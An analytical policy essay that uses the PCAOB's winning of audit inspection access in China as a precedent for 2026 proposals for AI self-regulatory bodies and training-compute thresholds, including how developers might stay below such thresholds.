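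The PCAOB made its determinations on mainland China and Hong Kong on December 16, 2021. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 registered firms there signed audits for 191 public companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion, including shares traded outside the United States (PCAOB, 2021). The SEC eventually put 174 companies on its final list, including Alibaba, Baidu and PetroChina.

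Under the original Act, a company that the SEC identified in the spring of 2022 could have faced a ban in 2024. The Senate voted in June 2021 to cut the Act's three-year period to two, which would have moved the ban to 2023. The change became law only on December 29, 2022, two weeks after China gave the PCAOB access. The possibility of a shorter deadline may have put pressure on the Chinese negotiators, and under the amended Act any later refusal of access would lead to a ban a year sooner.

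### The agreement of August 2022 and the first inspections

On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's finance ministry. It consisted of a statement of protocol and two further protocols, one on inspections and one on investigations. The law firm Miller Canfield called it the most detailed arrangement the PCAOB had made with any foreign jurisdiction (*U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, 2022).

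The PCAOB had set three conditions. It alone would choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine. Its staff would see complete audit papers and could keep what they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn testing whether China would keep to these terms. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They had not told the firms or the Chinese authorities of this choice until the agreement was signed. They chose audits of the kind China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. The inspectors added an eighth audit after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that the authorities withheld and redacted nothing and met both deadlines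 for transferring documents.

On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its determinations, which reset the count of years toward delisting for every company on the SEC's list. Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) reported in *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* that about 200 Chinese companies no longer faced delisting.

The PCAOB published its inspection reports in May 2023. In seven of the eight audits, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The seven were all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a finding does not mean that the client's accounts were false. Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, had noted the previous December that first-year inspections in other countries had also found numerous deficiencies.

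In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland firm $3 million and its Hong Kong firm $4 million for failing to detect or prevent widespread cheating on internal training tests. It also fined a smaller firm, Shandong Haoxin, and four of its staff a total of $940,000 in a case that involved a false audit report. In March 2024 it penalized three partners of KPMG China, according to a headline listed in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

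### Why the threat worked

The timing supports the PCAOB's view that the Act led China to agree. Years of talks without a threat to delist had failed, and the agreement came 20 months after the Act. The CSRC began helping with the PCAOB's document requests in April 2022, just after the SEC had put the first five companies on its final list. The PCAOB had an interest in praising a law that gave it more leverage. China may also have wanted foreign capital more in 2022 because its economy was slowing, but that does not explain why it accepted the specific terms it had resisted for so long.

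The Act made refusal expensive for companies that wanted access to the American market. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a client worth $10 billion. If delisting lowered the client's value by 10%, its shareholders would lose $1 billion, 200 times what the auditor would lose in a year without the client. Fines on the auditors could not have created that much pressure, and the auditors could not have opened their files without official permission anyway.

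The Chinese government had to permit the inspections, and it also had something to lose. American listings gave Chinese technology companies access to capital, and some of the companies at risk belonged to the state. A 1% fall in the value of the 191 companies the PCAOB counted would have cost shareholders $19 billion. To avoid such losses, China had to allow inspections that regulators in more than 50 other jurisdictions already allowed, by the National Law Review's count. A demand that it change its own auditing rules or accept a permanent American office would have been harder to meet.

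The Act's fixed deadline also helped, because it gave companies and investors several years to prepare, which made it more believable that the United States would go through with the ban. The PCAOB could instead have tried to revoke the Chinese audit firms' registration, but their clients would then have lost their auditors almost at once, which would also have hurt American shareholders.

The drug maker BeiGene, one of the first companies on the SEC's list, moved its audit to Ernst & Young's American firm. Other companies, including Alibaba, already had a second listing in Hong Kong. A market-access condition has less force against companies with such alternatives, and may have none against a foreign AI laboratory without American investors or customers.

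China could also withdraw the companies it considered most sensitive. On August 12, 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Once a company has left the American market and has no other reporting duties there, its auditor no longer needs to be registered with the PCAOB to audit it.

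### What the agreement did not secure

The PCAOB's access depends on China's continued consent. If the authorities obstruct an inspection, the PCAOB can make a new determination at any time, but it cannot send staff into an audit firm without their permission. If China refused access again, the two years of identification required before any ban would start over.

The two governments also described the access differently. The CSRC said that the Americans had obtained documents through Chinese regulators, who took part in interviews and treated some personal data in the files, according to the law firm Orrick (2022). The PCAOB said its inspectors saw everything without redactions. Both accounts may be accurate, because the agreement let inspectors view some personal data in full but not copy it. This access is still less direct than the PCAOB's access to American firms.

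Inspections can improve an audit firm's work, but they do not make its clients honest or put their managers within reach of American courts. EIN Presswire's *Rulemaking Petition Pursuant to the Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act (HFIAA)*, written by securities scholars, estimates that insiders at foreign companies listed in the United States avoided over $10 billion in losses by selling shares before the price fell. The scholars found that this trading was concentrated in countries that do not extradite to the United States, especially China. Congress needed a separate law to make those insiders disclose their trades.

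### The PCAOB and China in late 2026

The inspections in China have continued under a weaker PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. The PCAOB brought fewer enforcement actions that year than in 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and appointed three new board members and a new chairman, the retired Ernst & Young partner Demetrios Logothetis.

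In October 2026, Logothetis became the first head of the PCAOB to visit mainland China, where he spent four days. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the chairman of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin reports that the American side said it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation still depended on complete access. No determination against any jurisdiction was in effect at the end of 2025, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*.

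Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved changes to the underlying rule on November 2. In China, this shift could lead inspectors to request fewer files and so test the agreement less often, because they find out whether the authorities will release a sensitive file by asking for it.

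The PCAOB still uses its power over registration. In November 2026 it moved to strip 97 audit firms of their registration, the largest such group in its history, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026).

Washington is also examining the agreement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Some members of Congress want to restrict Chinese listings for reasons unrelated to auditing. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to limit access to American markets for companies that the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies. If Chinese companies could lose their American listings even when their auditors cooperate, China would gain less from keeping the audit files open.

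## The AI bodies proposed in 2026 and the firms they would miss

The PCAOB was able to inspect Chinese audit firms because an American law put their clients' stock market listings at risk. Most of the AI regulators proposed in 2026 would also need a law, and Congress has not passed one. The body that companies are actually planning, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would have no government backing, and its planners have not settled who may or must join.

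### Proposals for a body with federal backing

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The government could therefore already stop an American company from releasing a model, whether or not it belonged to an industry body. But developers had no settled rules to follow, and Thomas writes that neither they nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

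Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal AI regulation that month. Google proposed a body with FINRA's structure, called a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay proposing an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which would test the most powerful models before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to take part to deploy a model in the United States.

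A firm that refused to join would lose little in the first stage of Hassabis's plan but the whole American market in the second, so the length of the first stage matters a lot. Membership became compulsory for American brokers only 45 years after the Maloney Act. Hassabis wanted the proposed body to be running by the end of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea.

Days after Thomas's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Thomas thinks the SEC is a poor fit. It has more experience with self-regulatory organizations than any other agency, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would build the supervising agency around the Center for AI Standards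 and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that already tests frontier models.

The proposals broadly share the idea that models should meet a common standard before deployment. Thomas complains that they do not specify who would check compliance, or what would happen when a developer broke a rule or contested a decision. New Harquahala's long dispute over which grid standards applied to it suggests that these gaps could matter a great deal.

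### A design that binds every frontier developer

Thomas's own design answers more of these questions. A federal statute would require every developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute to belong to the self-regulatory organization. The supervising agency could also designate a company as covered if the company had plainly structured itself to avoid the rules.

A developer would have to pass safety evaluations before deploying any model, including one that only its own staff used. If Hassabis's condition on deployment in the United States covers only public releases, this requirement goes further. That matters because a company can do dangerous work with a model it never sells.

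The SRO's staff would examine developers and could order extra testing or closer monitoring. The supervising agency would handle major violations and could suspend a model already in use or impose a large fine. A developer that disputed a finding would first go through a settlement process. If that failed, the developer could appeal a formal decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

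American frontier developers would have to join the SRO. Foreign developers and companies that deploy open-weight models would have to follow rules without having a vote or helping to run the SRO, an arrangement closer to statutory registration than to membership.

Thomas wants the threshold to include startups that develop new models, so that the SRO represents their interests too. Members would elect the industry's representatives to the board, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.) A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the independent governors and a majority of the industry's representatives. This should produce governors whom the industry respects, but it lets the industry's representatives block a candidate they expect to be strict.

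The larger difficulty is that only Congress can make membership mandatory. Thomas suggests that, until it does, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust liability. When buying AI services, the government could then favor companies that follow the agreed standards. A developer with few federal customers could still stay out of the agreement.

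### SAFA: a body without the government

Stan reports that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

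OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information published the first detailed account nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), based on unnamed sources. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no public sign that they had.

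SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and work out how developers should keep safety promises they had already made. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some thought CAISI had too few resources for the job and wanted to add to the tests it already runs.

The membership terms were also undecided. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations was not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models needed evaluation.

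Without a law or a contract, however, SAFA could not make Meta submit a model for evaluation. The reports also do not describe any power to punish members or outsiders. SAFA would resemble Responsible Care, which could set duties for chemical makers only while they chose to belong. The three companies planning SAFA make some of the most widely used models, so it could cover a large share of AI use from the start. That coverage would offer less reassurance about rare disasters, because a single developer outside SAFA could cause one.

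Some people in the industry also worry that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors that have no part in writing its standards, especially open-source developers. One person who had worked with an earlier industry group doubted that another organization would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies just to answer public concern.

The main designs differ most in what they would do to a developer that refused to take part:

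| Design | Who would be covered | What a holdout would face |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers of the most powerful models | Little at first, then no deployment in the United States |
| Thomas's SRO | Every frontier developer, by law | The same rules as everyone else, and no deployment without passing evaluations |
| SAFA | Undecided | No penalty announced |
| Amodei's government regulator | Every frontier developer, by law | A government order blocking its model |

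The last row is the alternative favored by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, although his company is also helping to plan SAFA.

### Who has signed the voluntary agreements

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on AI safety and standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. SAFA's planners want a body better able to put standards into practice.

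The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, brought in Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), neither of which had been in the Forum. The Accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. Officials met the six signatories on December 3 to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company promised to set up a model-safety team and bring in an outside auditor by December 31. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

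| Company | In the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024 | Planning SAFA | Signed the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Meta could sign the Accord and still oppose a common regulator. ETV Bharat reports that the company wants each developer to take responsibility for its own products, without any public or private body governing them all. Under the Accord, each signatory hires its own auditor and answers to a committee of its own board, so a company can sign without giving its competitors any say over its models.

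The Accord therefore covers more of the leading developers than the SAFA plan, but requires less of them. It also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and developers outside the United States, so these companies can ignore its deadlines without breaking any promise.

### Amodei's case for a government regulator

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to airplanes, which a government agency must approve before they carry passengers. He argued that the government should require frontier models to be tested and audited, and that unsafe models should be kept off the market or withdrawn. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he considered existing transparency laws insufficient.

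OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, gave its evaluator no power to block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as a sharp difference between the two plans. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model that had failed its evaluation, so testing every developer would not by itself keep unsafe models off the market.

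On November 30, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They are mandatory risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on using AI to improve AI without human involvement, and control over how fast the industry's models advance. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, but it would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

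He argues against relying on self-regulation because, even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Utilities faced the same problem on the power grid before the 2003 blackout.

Amodei's position is compatible with a body like SAFA. He objects to self-regulation as "a complete solution", and his plan would let the government license private organizations to test models. An industry body could do some of that testing while the government kept the power to block a release, so a developer that left the body would still face the tests.

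Anthropic has also adopted some of the principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei expects good practices to spread partly through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest. This may work on developers that compete for the same staff. It gives a company little reason to change if its recruits and customers care more about speed, and the example of the ten firms suggests that such a company is the most likely to stay out.

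A law could cover every developer and still not change what they do. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk assessments but expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy them only on paper if it wanted to. He also notes that the developers that promised outside evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

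### Objections from other companies and the administration

Huang objects to the reasoning behind the calls for regulation, saying that predictions of AI destroying humanity are unscientific and irresponsible. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips most developers use to train their models, so it could lose sales if the industry slowed down. But his objection is also relevant to how much power a regulator needs. If the worst risks are remote, a firm that stays outside the rules does less harm, and voluntary standards among the largest developers may be enough.

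Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few dominant American companies writing them. In September he accused those companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Compulsory membership could make matters worse for him, because Cohere would have to obey a body run by its competitors. Independent governors and elected industry seats, as in Thomas's design, would reduce this danger but not remove it, because the largest companies would still supply much of the expertise.

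The argument about competition continues even if the power moves to a government agency. Fortune (2026) reports that critics of Amodei's approach fear rules that only Anthropic could easily meet and that would drive out startups and open-source models. Anthropic disputes the critics' account of what Amodei has said.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also want a government agency, but with a wider task. It would enforce safety testing, protect data and encourage competition, because they think laws aimed at a few frontier developers would not address many of the technology industry's other problems. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency all the advantages of an SRO. He doubts it would, because he thinks a regulator needs to pay AI engineers about $1 million a year and Congress does not allow such salaries for civil servants. Both sides would use a statute to cover every frontier developer,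 but they disagree about who should then write and enforce the rules.

Some members of Congress think all these plans are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The Trump administration has rejected mandatory licensing of AI models, and Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", so the administration won't support the kind of federal approval that Amodei wants. Yet in June it had suspended access to Anthropic's models without any licensing law, so its opposition to a standing system of approval has not stopped it from intervening in particular cases.

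### The position in December 2026

The administration has not said what, if anything, should follow the Accord. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has yet to deliver its report. The report could recommend a federal role in a body like SAFA or let the companies continue without one.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only weaker state laws, so states could set stricter rules. Duties like these would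 apply to every developer the law covered, whether or not it joined SAFA.

Passing such a bill will be difficult. Senators usually need 60 votes to end debate, so even a united Democratic majority would need four Republicans. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to work on AI safety bills.

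## Which AI developers a threshold covers, and how firms could stay below it

A law that made AI developers join an SRO would have to define which developers it covered. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already written such definitions for their AI safety laws. All four measure training compute, the total number of calculations used to build a model, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

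### The lines drawn so far

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. A developer that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic facts about each frontier model it releases and report serious safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

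New York and Illinois use the same two figures. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The bill from Sanders and Casar uses the same threshold and would pause work on models above it until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

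| Law or proposal | Line | Affiliates | Later training | Who may change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Count toward revenue | Counts | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Count toward revenue | Counts | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Count toward revenue | Counts | Legislature |
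| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | No revenue test | Counts | European Commission |
| Sanders-Casar bill | At least 10^25 FLOP | No rule in the sponsors' summary | The pause would bar fine-tuning of covered models | Secretary of the new department, every year |
| Thomas's proposal | At least 10^26 FLOP | No general rule, but designation of companies built to evade | Not specified | Supervising agency |

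In the three states, officials can only recommend a new threshold. California's Department of Technology must do so every year. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) gives a similar task to a new office in the state's financial regulator, starting in 2028. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives it to the state's emergency management agency, whose first report is due by January 2029. A federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would instead let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule. The European Commission can update its own threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act gives it no formula for doing so.

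The power to change the threshold matters because training runs are growing quickly. If the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as it has recently, it will be ten times larger in about 18 months.

### Working out a model's training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It performs about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only these active parameters.

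Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 4% below the states' threshold. The developer then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. If this takes another 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. All three states count the extra compute, because their totals include "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" as well as the original run. A law that counted only the original run would not cover this model.

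The formula fits reinforcement learning less well. Much of the compute goes to generating attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may train the model on only some of them. An accurate total therefore depends on the developer's own records.

Outsiders without those records have to estimate a model's compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, uses test scores to do this for many models whose compute is undisclosed. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for one model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator using the same method would have wrongly placed that model above the EU's threshold. Yet none of the existing rules includes an independent technical way to check the compute a developer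 reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### How many models and firms each line catches

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They came from a fairly varied group of 12 developers that included the oil company Aramco and the French startup Mistral. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold. It put only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and it labeled the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative, so the states' threshold covered one or two companies.

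Both thresholds will cover more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. In July 2026 Thomas wrote that only a handful of models on the market exceeded 10^26, which would put the count at the low end of Epoch AI's range. But he gives no list, and developers often do not disclose how much compute they used for training.

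An SRO's membership would grow more slowly than these totals, because a company with five covered models joins only once. Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals include models that nobody offers in the regulator's territory.

A threshold could also move with the industry, covering any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. "Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year covered by such a threshold through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a model could drop out of coverage because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the model itself was no safer. A developer planning a training run near the threshold would also have to guess how large its competitors' next models would be.

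### Trimming or splitting the work

A developer just above a threshold can get below it by training on slightly less data. With the same 4 × 10^11 parameters, training on 4.2 × 10^13 tokens would take 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP, while 4.1 × 10^13 tokens would take 9.84 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. The developer would give up about 2% of its data and probably very little capability. A company planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 90%, so this would tempt only firms near the threshold.

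A developer could not stay below the threshold in the three states by splitting one run into stages, because they add the stages together. Splitting the work between companies is harder to prevent. Suppose one company trains the model in the example with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to a sister company, which adds the 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and so brings the total over the threshold. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and on a literal reading neither company has used enough. The affiliate rule does not change this, because it combines the companies' revenue but not their compute.

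New York and Illinois are better equipped to counter this maneuver because both define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". That would let them treat the two companies as one developer, much as NERC adds together solar plants that share a connection. California's definitions include no such phrase, although a court might still treat the companies as one.

The affiliate rule stops a company with $3 billion in revenue from staying below the threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary with no revenue. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, thinks affiliates could include major investors. But the definition depends on control, so an investor with a small stake and no say in the company would probably not count.

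These are all possible maneuvers rather than known cases. Developers do train models in stages, but they do so because it produces better models.

### Distillation and borrowed models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Training a small model with 3 × 10^10 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about 3% of the compute used to train the large model in the example, and below both the states' threshold and the EU's.

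Distillation is common and developers do it openly. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on answers from its R1 model. Small models cost less to run, so a developer that distills one is not necessarily avoiding a threshold.

A company that distills its own large model remains a frontier developer because it trained the large one. But a company that distills a competitor's model, by training on its answers, does not become a frontier developer under the state laws, even though it may get some of the same abilities.

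New York originally closed part of this gap with a clause that the amended law dropped. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The original New York State Senate bill required developers to assess that cost themselves from average published cloud prices. The small model in the example would have been a borderline case. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training takes 2.5 million chip-hours. That costs $5 million at $2 an hour, which is not above the limit, but $7.5 million at $3 an hour.

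The EU covers some distilled models in a different way, because a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If the large model in the example generated all 2 × 10^13 training tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that alone would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and put the small model over the EU's threshold. If it generated only a tenth of them, the small model's total would be 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

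A firm can also start from another developer's model and modify it, which is ordinary business too. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is less clear whether a firm that heavily retrains another developer's model is covered, because the states count the original training run toward the model's total compute, but the firm did not perform that run.

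Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25. A firm could therefore use 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a new model, to modify this one and stay below the one-third limit.

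The rule is easy to apply if the original developer has published its compute. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A treaty proposal by Scher addresses this by setting a separate limit on training after the original run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and later training above 10^23 FLOP.

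### Spending compute on answers, and reporting late

Developers can also make a model perform better by letting it work longer on each question. For a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP and one of 100,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^16 FLOP. The longer answer may solve a much harder problem, but none of the compute used to produce it counts as training compute.

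This shift toward longer reasoning is well documented. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of models such as OpenAI's o1 from their test scores, because extra compute during use had improved those scores. Firms might also use longer reasoning to stay below a threshold, but this is a hypothesis, since better performance is reason enough to use it. Some of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would limit longer reasoning anyway by capping a computing cluster's processing speed, whatever the cluster is used for.

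A developer could also cross the threshold and delay telling anyone. California requires the report on a new model only when the developer releases it to others, so a developer can use the model internally for months before reporting it. However, a large developer must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU has a stricter deadline and requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

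New York bars a large frontier developer from developing or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. A full year's delay would cost $365,000 in penalties, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to have to file. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law's main duties and up to $3 million for later ones, but even these amounts are small for such a company.

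### What firms do near other size limits

Firms in other fields react to size limits. French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council. The economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

Later comparisons with payroll records suggest that much of this pattern came from firms reporting fewer employees than they had. For AI, the two kinds of avoidance need different remedies. A regulator can lower the threshold or phase in the duties if developers really train smaller models, but it needs access to their computing records if they misreport.

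An AI regulator could look for the same pattern, with many models reported at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and few at 1.1 × 10^26. But few models are likely to be near the threshold in any year, so it would be hard to tell avoidance from chance.

### Capability tests and designation

A compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve, even if nobody tries to evade it. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need only 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, so it would fall below the states' threshold while being just as dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer evaluation.

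Thomas proposes that the supervising agency eventually replace the compute threshold with a test of what models can do. The rules would then cover a model that could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack, however it was trained. Such a test would catch distilled models and models that use a lot of computing power to answer each question.

The drawback of a capability test is that developers can't be sure in advance whether it will cover them. California tells its Department of Technology to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two. A capability test is hard to apply before training because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. It also requires someone to test models that are not yet covered, and results can vary with the tools and time that testers give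 the model.

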